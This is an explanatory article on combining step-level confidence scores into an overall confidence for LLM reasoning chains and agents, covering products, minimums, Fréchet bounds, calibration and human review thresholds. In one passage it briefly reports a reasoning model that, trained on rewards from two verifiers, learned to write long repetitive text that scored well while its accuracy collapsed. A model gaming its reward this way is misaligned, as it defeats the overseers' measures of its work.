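# Combining Step-Level Confidence into an Overall Confidence for Multistep Model Reasoning

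## What a step's confidence measures and what the overall number should predict

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually works through a hard problem in writing before it answers. At each step it may recall a fact, draw an inference or do a sum, and these ordered steps make up a reasoning chain. The term also covers the actions of an agent, which is a model that searches the web, runs code or sends messages on someone's behalf. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and the observations it received in return.

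Several methods assign each step of a chain a step confidence, a number from 0 to 1. An overseer, the person or program that has to decide whether to rely on the result, would rather have one number for the whole chain, which requires a rule for combining the step confidences. The obvious rule is to multiply them. Other rules keep only the lowest or the last, or trace how doubt about one claim affects another. Another approach ignores the steps and uses an end-to-end judgment, a single confidence in the whole chain. These approaches can give very different answers for the same chain. Some of the disagreement is about probability theory, but much of it arises because people assign step confidences without deciding what they are probabilities of, and ask for an overall number without deciding what it should predict.

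In the invented example used throughout, a traveller asks a model when a train will arrive, and the model works it out in five steps.

| Step | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The traveller means the direct afternoon train | 0.95 |
| 2 | On ordinary days that train leaves at 14:10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | The journey takes 1 hour 35 minutes | 0.99 |
| 4 | A holiday timetable applies on the day of travel | 0.80 |
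| 5 | The holiday train leaves half an hour later, so it arrives at 16:15 | 0.95 |

Real chains are longer and less orderly. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the written reasoning of five models into small functional units, and one model, QwQ-32B, averaged 456 units per problem on competition mathematics. The units did not form a simple sequence, because models backtrack, check their work and abandon approaches. The boundaries between steps are also partly a matter of convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that simple rules split the text at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step depends on the formatting of the model's training text. If the model had written step 5 as two lines, one for the departure and one for the arrival, there would be six confidences to combine, even though the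 reasoning would be the same.

### What a step score can mean

The 0.95 on step 5 might be the probability that the step follows from the previous ones, in which case only an arithmetic error matters. It might instead be the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on whether the earlier claims are true. If no holiday timetable applies, the train arrives at 15:45, and step 5 is false even though the model derived it correctly. (On this reading the numbers in the table are hard to reconcile, because an arrival time that depends on the holiday timetable can hardly be more certain than the timetable.) Or the number might be a forecast, the probability that the final answer will be right given the progress so far. The difference is clearest at step 3, where the journey time is nearly certain but the chance of ending with the right arrival time is surely below 0.99, because the model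 has yet to work out whether the holiday timetable applies.

Lee and Hockenmaier call these criteria validity, groundedness and utility. Validity is whether the step's inference is correct. Groundedness is whether its claim is true according to the material supplied with the question, which is somewhat narrower than truth. Utility is the step's contribution to a correct answer. In their example, a step puts Einstein's death in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76.

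If every earlier step is true, a valid deduction from them is also true. We can therefore call a step sound when it introduces no error of its own, whether a bad inference or a false fact. A conditional step confidence is the probability that a step is sound given that all earlier steps are sound, and a marginal step confidence is the probability that it is sound regardless of whether the earlier steps are. The table does not specify whether the numbers in the train example are conditional or marginal, and many methods that produce such numbers do not specify this either.

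The forecast is a different quantity altogether. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, write it as

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t).

*Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition for the question alone, the question with a partial answer, and the question with a finished answer. Each q_t already reflects doubts about earlier steps, so multiplying these forecasts would count the same doubt repeatedly, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out. For scores of step correctness, however, multiplying or taking the minimum is generally acceptable.

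A process verifier, a model that scores each step of a solution, can be slightly better than another at picking solutions with correct final answers but much worse at identifying wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained several of these verifiers, including one on 264,000 solutions in which people had marked whether each step was correct, and another on 860,000 solutions with labels forecasting whether each step would lead to a correct final answer. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the verifier trained on human labels scored an average of 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on forecasts scored 40.1. When the task was to pick the best of eight candidate solutions, the verifier trained on forecasts picked one with a correct final answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels.

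It can also be unclear whether a step's confidence refers to that step alone or to all the reasoning so far. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model label every step in thousands of chains for both whether the step itself introduced something false or unsupported and whether the reasoning had gone wrong by that point. The two labels can differ because a step with no new error can come after the reasoning has already gone wrong. In chains from a small DeepSeek model, 14% of steps introduced an error, while 28% were at points where the reasoning had gone wrong. For a Llama model, the rates were 39% and 59%.

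A similar choice arises for agents. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast a label for whether a step achieved its local goal with a label for whether success is still possible afterwards. Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. The purchase meets the local goal, but the agent may no longer be able to complete the task within its budget. The label based on recoverability handles such cases properly and makes it much easier to define how steps combine. However, nobody can observe it at the time, and estimating whether an agent can still succeed is more or less the problem that the step scores were meant to help with.

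### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a step's confidence is to ask the model for it. In its main experiments, *Last Step Matters* (2026) collects a stated confidence with every tool call (an agent's request to an outside program). It also tries asking for confidence in a separate question after each step. In principle, a stated number can measure whatever the question asks for, but models tend to give high numbers.

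Token probabilities are another source of step confidence. A model produces text in tokens, roughly word fragments, and computes a probability for each. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (2026) compares two ways of turning these into one score per step: multiplying the token probabilities, or averaging the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread probability across the possible tokens at each point. Entropy worked better overall. The product shrinks as a step gets longer, so a step can look doubtful just because it is wordy. Twenty tokens at 0.99 each give 0.82, and sixty give 0.55. Rescaling can leave scores almost indistinguishable. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), one rescaled score put all 300 test problems between 0.802 and 0.818. Token probabilities also measure how expected the wording was. Liu, Chen and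 colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, stress that a logically flawed step can have high token probability, while a correct but unusual step can have a low one.

Another way to measure confidence in a step is to run the model repeatedly and check for agreement. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version that samples new continuations from the point just before a step and takes the fraction consistent with the original step. Liu and colleagues compare each step with the steps of sampled solutions that reached the right answer. Their method works without access to a model's internals, but its basic form requires knowing which answers were right. Plain agreement needs no answer key, so it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

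Finally, a step's score can come from a trained process verifier. In the design of Li and colleagues, a marker follows each step, and the score is the probability the verifier gives to "yes" rather than "no" at that marker. To produce the training labels, a model writes 16 continuations from a given point in a solution, and the label is the share that reach the correct answer. Sixteen is a small sample, so if the true chance of success is 0.8, the observed share has a standard error of 0.1. Li and colleagues therefore train their verifier to produce both an estimated chance of success and a measure of how far to trust that estimate. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations and got their best results by counting a step as correct if any of them succeeded. This standard is lenient, since a step that leaves a one-in-four chance of a right answer will pass it nine times out of ten.

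### What the overall number should predict

Even if the step scores are perfectly clear, an overseer has to choose whether the combined number should predict that every step is sound, that the final answer is correct, or that the task is accomplished. In the train example, if the ordinary departure is really 14:25 and the holiday train leaves only 15 minutes later, steps 2 and 5 both contain an error, but the errors cancel and the final answer of 16:15 is correct. If the traveller also wanted a friend to come to the station, and the model sent the friend the correct time but the wrong station, the task has failed even though the answer is correct.

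Right answers with faulty reasoning are common enough to matter. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer. A well-calibrated overall confidence would therefore average 0.65 if it predicts a right answer, but 0.55 if it predicts a right answer with no error in the reasoning. In 22 of the 24 mixed cases, the model repaired the error, made it in an exploratory branch or a side remark, or made a numerical slip that didn't make the answer wrong. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

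The gap grows as chains get longer and wander more. Lee and colleagues traced faulty steps in three reasoning models and found that 79.6% never fed into the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from supplied documents, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. A rule that counts a whole chain as wrong because of any bad step will therefore be too pessimistic for predicting correct answers from models that explore and correct themselves.

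An overseer who worries that a model reached an acceptable result by an unacceptable route cares about the steps for their own sake, so the final answer is not always the better target. But it is much harder to establish whether the reasoning is sound than whether the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues, who are motivated by this concern about unacceptable routes, compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. The two sources agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of cases and on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3%. When both identified a first wrong step, they picked the same one only 51.4% of the time.

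Lin and colleagues define success for the task as a whole, without reference to its steps. This seems right for agents, since an agent whose search fails can search again. Task success is equivalent to success at every step only if failed steps are never repaired. What a confidence should predict also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence before it reasons, as a forecast of how often it would solve such a problem, and another afterwards, about the answer it reached. Swapping the two training targets was especially harmful on unfamiliar kinds of question.

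### Calibration and discrimination

Once the target is fixed, a confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the observed success rate. For example, 80% of results given a confidence of 0.8 should succeed. It is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups results into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and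 y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

Suppose a model gives ten answers and eight are right. Score A is 0.8 for every answer. Score B is 0.6 for each of the eight right answers and 0.4 for each of the two wrong ones. Score C is 1.0 for five of the right answers and 0.6 for the other five answers, three of which are right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
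| Score A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Score B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Score C | 0 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Score B perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but its values, taken literally, give the right answers only slightly more than a 50% chance of being correct. The Brier score does not distinguish A from B. It is better for C, which is calibrated and also gives some information about individual answers.

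In practice, too, one quality can improve while the other gets worse. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for combining confidences in an agent's claims, reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.10 compared with a simpler baseline, but AUROC also fell, from 0.73 to 0.68. Given enough past results to learn from, a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can often correct a fault like B's, but no rescaling can fix A, because its scores have no order to preserve.

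All these measures depend as much on the target, meaning what the score is supposed to predict, as on the score itself. Assigning a confidence of 0.65 to all 237 physics solutions gives a calibration error of practically zero if the target is a correct answer, but 0.10 if the target is entirely sound reasoning.

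## Multiplying the confidences of the steps

Multiplying the five confidences in the train example gives

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.64.

The product is 0.64, even though no step scores below 0.80. If the five numbers are conditional step confidences, 0.64 is exactly the probability that every step is sound, and a rule that gives a different figure is wrong about that probability. Most problems with the product arise when people multiply other kinds of numbers or use the result to predict something other than whether every step is sound.

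### What the chain rule guarantees

Let S_t stand for "step t is sound". The definition of conditional probability gives Pr(S_1 and S_2) = Pr(S_1) × Pr(S_2 | S_1). Treating the first two steps as a single event and applying the definition again brings in the third step, and so on to the end of the chain:

Pr(all n steps sound) = Pr(S_1) × Pr(S_2 | S_1) × Pr(S_3 | S_1, S_2) × … × Pr(S_n | all earlier steps sound).

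This is the chain rule of probability, and each factor on the right is a conditional step confidence. The derivation does not assume that errors are independent, so the rule still holds when two steps rely on the same web page, or when a model that misreads the question is also prone to misread the data. Such dependence only changes the values of the factors.

Multiplying marginal step confidences requires the extra assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose 0.90 and 0.80 are marginal confidences in steps 2 and 4 (the ordinary departure time and the holiday timetable), and the model took both facts from one page of the railway's website. Suppose also that whenever the page is wrong about the departure, it is wrong about the holiday too. Then both steps are sound with probability 0.80, not the 0.72 that comes from multiplying the marginal confidences. The confidence in step 4 given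 that step 2 is sound is 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89, and 0.90 × 0.89 gives the correct 0.80. If the other three steps are unaffected, the whole chain is sound with probability 0.71 rather than 0.64.

Multiplying the steps' marginal confidences gives the correct overall confidence when each step is as likely to be sound after a run of sound steps as it is in general, which is true if errors are independent. The product is too low if errors cluster and too high if they tend not to coincide. Without knowing how the errors depend on each other, one can only give a range for the overall confidence.

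Conditional scores are also easier to define. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that steps after an error inherit it, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to be individually correct. A conditional score avoids this problem because it covers only the case in which all earlier steps are correct. An overseer can ask a model directly how likely step 4 is to be sound, supposing steps 1 to 3 are sound, but the answer may still reflect uncertainty about steps 1 to 3.

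The theorem also requires all the factors to be based on the same evidence. A process verifier like that of Li and colleagues computes each score only from the steps so far. If step 5 had the train arriving before it left, a human reader would doubt the earlier steps, but the verifier's score for step 2 would stay at 0.90.

Even if the confidence in each step is calibrated, the product may not be. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between the average product and the true probability that every step succeeds. One part of the bound grows with the dependence between the steps' outcomes, and the other grows with the correlation among the reported confidences, which step-level calibration does not limit. Even if the average product were exactly right, individual products of 0.3 and 0.9 could both be very inaccurate.

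Models can still produce good step scores, at least in mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model reads a solution up to step k and gives a probability that step k is correct. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, these probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.972. Recalibrating with 100 labels cut their calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. Even small errors grow when the confidences are multiplied. In the train example, the correct product would be 0.61 if every confidence were 0.011 too high, and 0.42 if every one were 0.073 too high.

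### Length and step size

If every step has the same probability e of introducing an error, given that the earlier steps are sound, the chain confidence is (1 − e)^n for n steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores solutions by this product and notes that the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so the chance that it falls on step k is (1 − e)^(k−1) × e. The chain confidence drops only a little over the first few steps but becomes very low in long chains. The last column below uses the average length that Lee and colleagues found for QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems.

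| Confidence in each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 456 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Each of the 456 units would have to be about 99.9% reliable for the whole to do as well as the five-step train example. When step scores are middling, even a short chain has a low product. Ought's tutorial page *checking reasoning steps* multiplies 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 to get 0.18, and notes that more steps should generally mean a lower product.

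The product should fall somewhat with length, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. Conditional scores keep it from falling merely because the model used more line breaks. Suppose again that the model writes step 5 as two lines, one for the departure and one for the arrival. The chain rule also applies within the step, so the two new confidences must multiply to the old one. They might be 0.97 and 0.98, which multiply to about 0.95, and the confidence for the whole chain stays at 0.64.

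The product does fall if each half keeps the original 0.95. Splitting step 5 alone then lowers the chain's confidence from 0.64 to 0.61. Splitting all five steps in half lowers it to 0.41, and splitting each into ten pieces lowers it to 0.01, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. A model that gives 0.95 to any step that looks fine, whatever its size, will produce this effect.

Real judges can also err in the opposite direction. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini under-rated reasoning steps of up to 200 characters by about 7 to 10 percentage points, and longer steps by about 30. (Position may explain part of the difference, because long steps tend to come late in a chain, where the model is also harsher.) A judge with this bias would score a long step that is sound 95% of the time at about 0.65. If the same content were split into two short steps, each sound about 97.5% of the time and scored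 10 points too low, their scores would multiply to 0.77. Splitting the chain more finely would raise the product, again with no change in the reasoning. An overseer who wants to compare products across chains therefore has to fix the step size or test how it affects the scores.

### Sound steps and right answers

The product estimates the probability that every step is sound, and an answer can be right without that. Let P be the product and let r be the chance that a chain containing an error still ends in the right answer. If a fully sound chain always gives the right answer, then

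Pr(right answer) = P + (1 − P) × r.

The product equals the probability of a right answer only if r is zero, and estimates of r are well above zero. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, r is about 0.22 (24 of the 107 flawed solutions), which would raise the probability in the train example from 0.64 to 0.72. In the *GRACE* benchmark, r is about one half, which would raise it to 0.82 instead.

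So the product is better understood as a lower bound on the probability that the answer is right. The gap between the two tends to grow with the number of steps. For 100 steps at 0.99 each, P is 0.37, but if r is 0.5, the answer is right 68% of the time. Models that check and correct their own work are likely to have a higher r, and they also write the longest chains.

An overseer who cares about the answer can close the gap in two ways. One is to estimate r from past results and apply the formula, although r may well differ between kinds of problem. The other is to count a step as an error only if it makes the right answer unreachable. That makes r zero by definition, but someone has to determine when the right answer has become unreachable.

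### Scores that should not be multiplied

The scores for the reasoning chain in the train example could either rate the reasoning so far or forecast whether the final answer will be right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains its verifier on the first kind, labeling each opening stretch of a solution by whether it contains any error. Li and colleagues' scores are forecasts. The table shows what the scores would be in each case, assuming that a right answer requires all five steps to be sound and that the model's text gives the forecaster no new information.

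| Step | This step is sound, given that earlier ones are | All steps so far are sound | The final answer will be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

All three columns describe the same beliefs about the same chain, but multiplying the numbers gives the right chain confidence only for the first. Multiplying the second column counts the doubt about step 1 five times, and multiplying the third counts the doubt about every step five times. In both of those columns, the last number is already the chain confidence.

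There is a correct way to multiply forecasts, but it leads back to the same place. Let q_0 be the forecast before the first step and q_t the forecast after step t. The ratio q_t / q_(t−1) measures how much step t changed the prospects. Multiplying q_0 by all the ratios cancels everything except the final forecast:

q_0 × (q_1 / q_0) × (q_2 / q_1) × … × (q_n / q_(n−1)) = q_n.

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) use the same cancellation when analyzing process verifiers. They show that the plain product of forecasts is a biased estimate of whether the answer is right, even when every forecast is perfect. With perfect scores of step correctness, both the product and the minimum are unbiased. This second result is modest, because perfect correctness scores are always 0 or 1, and the product and minimum of such scores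 are equal.

Their experiments are more informative because they use imperfect scores. Two 7-billion-parameter models wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and verifier scores were used to weight a vote among the answers. With forecasting scores, the product did poorly in every setting, because each additional factor below 1 pushes the vote towards solutions with fewer steps. With scores trained on human labels of step correctness, the product did about as well as the minimum. The ratios can also be used to choose which partial solutions to continue. Feng and colleagues did this with the square roots of such ratios, and one of their models solved 60.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level problems. The best vote with an ordinary verifier solved 55.2%.

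### Choosing among solutions

The best-known early use of the product is in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They trained a process verifier on about 800,000 human labels, covering the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and computed it by multiplying the step scores. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, mainly to simplify the comparison with other training methods and to limit the cost. As a result, the verifier learned only from steps whose predecessors were all acceptable, so its scores should approximate the conditional step confidences that the chain rule requires.

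For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and the verifier picked the one with the highest product of step scores. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score instead gave 77.6%. These figures count steps that labellers marked "neutral" as correct. Counting them as incorrect reversed the order, with 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum. These gaps amount to three problems and two problems, so the test hardly distinguishes the two rules. Lightman and colleagues report that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. They had trained their model to write one step per line in a regular format, which probably kept this bias small.

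Picking the best solution also tests only how the products rank the solutions. If every product were half its proper value, the verifier would still pick the same ones. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their verifier was slightly biased toward approving steps, so its products were probably somewhat too high as probabilities, but this error can't be detected from the selection results.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the chain rule into training with a method they call Conditional Reward Modeling. At each step t, their verifier estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at that step given that it has not gone wrong before. As in the redefinition of error described above, reasoning has "gone wrong" when it can no longer lead to the right answer. The chain confidence is the product of 1 − h(t) over all steps. Training raises this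 product for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for solutions with a wrong answer. For solutions with a wrong answer, training also raises the probability that the reasoning first went wrong at the labelled step z, which is h(z) multiplied by 1 − h(t) for every earlier step.

The results are mostly good. With a verifier built on a small Qwen model, choosing among 128 solutions per MATH500 problem gave the right answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process verifier and 49.2% for an outcome verifier, which gives one score to a whole solution. With only eight solutions to choose from, the ordinary process verifier did better, 54.2% to 53.0%. The ordinary process verifier scored each solution by its lowest step score, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the combining rule. The advantage was clearer when the verifier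 guided a search by scoring partial solutions with the running product. A larger Qwen verifier reached 64.1% on the same problems with 100 samples, while the best alternative reached 61.1%.

The verifier needed the training term that locates the first wrong step. Without it, accuracy fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128, so adding candidates only gave the verifier more chances to pick a bad solution. Applying the term to just 10% of the relevant data raised accuracy with 128 candidates to 47.6%. A product trained only to agree with final outcomes can evidently fit them in many ways, most of which provide little information about individual steps.

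Zhang, Shan and colleagues also used log(1 − h(t)) as a reward for training a model to reason. These rewards sum to the logarithm of the chain confidence. When the rewards came from two other verifiers, the model learned to write long, repetitive text that scored well, while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen with the conditional verifier, and the model solved 77.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% with the other two. One plausible reason is that log(1 − h(t)) is never positive, so an extra step cannot raise the total reward. The product's decay with length makes it awkward as a forecast but is useful here because it discourages padding.

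Zhang, Shan and colleagues also mixed solutions to different questions and ranked them all by score. Multiplying the step confidences again separated right solutions from wrong ones better than the alternatives. An overseer needs scores that are comparable across questions, since a real system handles many different ones. But this ranking result does not establish that chains scored at 0.64 succeed 64% of the time.

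### Multiplying token probabilities

A model computes each token's probability given the text before it, so by the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly that text, not the probability that the text is correct. *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks solutions by this product, multiplying the probability of the written reasoning by the probability of the answer given the reasoning. It does this by adding the logarithms, which gives the same ranking. With six solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method chose a right answer to 53.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 46.3% for taking the most common answer.

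The penalty for wordiness that affects single steps becomes so large over a whole page of text that the score itself is useless to an overseer, because even flawless reasoning might score one in a billion billion. Leang and colleagues obtained similar results when they divided out the length, so brevity does not explain the method's success. The evidence supports using text probability to rank solutions to the same problem, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is to be sound.

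*CER* (Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) multiplies over far fewer tokens. It computes a step's confidence by multiplying the token probabilities of only the intermediate result that ends the step, such as a number or a name. The idea is that a model may be unsure how to phrase a thought but sure of the result. Since these results are short, the penalty for wordiness is small. In tests with four models on five datasets, multiplying gave higher accuracy than average entropy in 16 of 20 comparisons.

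Across steps, though, their main method takes a weighted average instead of multiplying, with weight 1 for step 1, weight 2 for step 2, and so on. For the train example, this gives 0.91. The method then samples ten chains per question, adds up the confidences of the chains that agree on an answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. Accuracy rose by up to 7.4 percentage points over the best alternative on mathematics questions and by up to 5.8 on general-knowledge questions. Razghandi and colleagues also tried the product and the minimum across steps and found comparable accuracy. The rules led to similar choices among ten chains for the same question, but they are not interchangeable for an overseer deciding whether to trust a single chain, because 0.64 and 0.91 would lead to very different decisions.

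### Sending low products to a person

*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses the product to decide which cases a person should review. The paper's system tests a chatbot that answers questions about Vietnamese news. A judge model compares each of the chatbot's answers with a reference answer and labels it true, false or, if the chatbot declined to answer, not given. To choose the label, the judge writes and answers up to K questions of its own, stating a confidence each time. The system multiplies these confidences, and if the product falls below a threshold, a person reviews the case.

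One question was about the type of coins in a treasure. The reference answer was 2,584 silver coins, with their dates and the kings they depicted, but the chatbot's answer mentioned only silver coins. The judge assigned a confidence of 0.7 to the match on material, and 0.5 and 0.3 to its assessments of the missing details. These multiply to about 0.1, so the case went to a person. The human annotators also disagreed about it.

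On 300 question-and-answer pairs, with K set to 5 and a threshold of 0.4, the filter caught over 90% of the wrong labels from one judge, GPT-4o mini, while sending under 30% of all cases for review. Reviewing the same number of cases at random would have caught under 30% of them. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the same settings caught only about 60% of the wrong labels and sent around 45% of cases for review. The filter's performance therefore depends heavily on which model states the confidences, and an overseer cannot reuse one judge's threshold for another.

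The threshold also has no fixed meaning as a probability. Dang and colleagues multiply the confidences because they treat each one as an independent estimate of reliability, but the judge's questions all concern the same pair of answers, so its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The judge also chooses how many questions to ask, which changes the average confidence it needs to clear the threshold. To clear 0.4, the geometric mean of its confidences must be about 0.74 with three questions and about 0.83 with five. A judge that asks more questions about an answer is therefore more likely to send it to a person, even if its confidence at each step is the same.

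## Taking the weakest step, the last step or the average

If an overseer has a marginal confidence for each step but doesn't know how errors in different steps depend on each other, they can only bound the probability that every step is sound. These bounds still rule out some popular ways of combining scores.

### What the step confidences establish by themselves

A chain can be entirely sound only if its weakest step is sound, so the probability that all steps are sound cannot exceed the lowest step confidence. For the other end of the range, call 1 − p_t the doubt about step t. The chain fails if at least one step is unsound, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

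max(0, 1 − [(1 − p_1) + … + (1 − p_n)]) ≤ Pr(all n steps sound) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_n).

These are the Fréchet bounds. In the train example, the doubts are 0.05, 0.10, 0.01, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.41, so the probability that the whole chain is sound is between 0.59 and 0.80. It is 0.59 if no two steps are ever wrong together, and 0.80 if the other steps are wrong only when step 4 (the holiday timetable) is wrong too.

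The range also holds if the five numbers are conditional step confidences. The probability that every step is sound is then their product, 0.64, and a product of probabilities always lies between these two bounds. Their average, 0.92, is above the range, so it can't be the probability that every step is sound, however the steps depend on one another.

Longer chains have wider ranges. For 20 steps at 0.99 each, the range is 0.80 to 0.99. For 100 such steps, it is 0 to 0.99, which is almost useless to an overseer.

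With two steps, one more number settles the matter. Count a sound step as 1 and an unsound step as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes. Then

Pr(both sound) = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)).

For steps 2 and 4 of the train example, the probability that both are correct is 0.72 + 0.12ρ. In the earlier case where both facts come from one web page, this probability is 0.80, so the correlation is ρ = 0.67, the highest that confidences of 0.90 and 0.80 allow.

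Calibrating each step separately does not determine ρ. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides whether each of two steps is sound. If both steps are sound only on heads, a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the chain is sound half the time. If the first step is sound only on heads and the second only on tails, 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated for each, but the chain is never sound. Multiplying the step confidences gives 0.25 in both cases, instead of the correct values of 0.5 and 0.

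With three or more steps, even knowing each step's confidence and the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine the probability that all the steps are sound. Suppose steps 1 and 2 are each sound when a separate fair coin lands heads, and step 3 is sound exactly when the two coins match. Each step is then sound half the time, every pair is uncorrelated, and all three are sound a quarter of the time. If step 3 is instead sound exactly when the coins differ, the individual probabilities and pairwise correlations stay the same, but the three steps are never all sound.

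### Adding up the doubts

The lower Fréchet bound has a counterpart in logic. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) defines the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If the argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as that sum, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. So if a conclusion needs 100 premises that each have a 1% chance of being false, its probability could be as low as 0.

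Redundancy in an argument can make its conclusion more reliable. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all the answers, but the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats remains true with up to 29 false answers among the 629. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the first conclusion has no guaranteed probability above zero, while the second has at most a 21% chance of being false (629 × 0.01 / 30). If the errors are independent, that chance is practically zero. But Adams and Levine stress that independence is an inductive assumption, which needs support from experience and does not follow from logic.

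The same applies to a model that checks its own work. Suppose the model finds a second source for the holiday timetable, also with a confidence of 0.80, and either source would be enough. The doubt about the timetable drops from 0.20 to 0.04 if the two sources fail independently, but stays at 0.20 if the second copied the first. The guarantee has to allow for copying, so it doesn't improve without evidence that the sources fail independently.

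Safety engineers use this bound in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidences in the claims that evidence supports directly, as long as the reasoning between claims is deductive. Otherwise they add up the doubts about the subclaims, a method they call sound but often highly conservative. (Adams and Levine's theorem covers only deductive steps, so any doubt about an inference should be added to the sum as well.)

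*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that both methods need less information and computation than Bayesian networks or belief functions. It suggests the sum of doubts for small arguments whose parts already have strong support. The train example shows why the argument should be small. Its sum-of-doubts figure of 0.59 is close to the product of 0.64, but five more steps with the same confidences would lower the product to 0.41 and the sum-of-doubts figure to 0.18.

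### The weakest step

Most systems that use process verifiers take the lowest score, the last score or an average, and few calculate bounds. How well these rules work depends on what the scores mean. The table below shows the result of applying each rule to the three kinds of score from the train example in the previous section. The correct chain confidence is 0.64 in every column.

| Rule | This step is sound, given that earlier ones are | All steps so far are sound | The final answer will be right |
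|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

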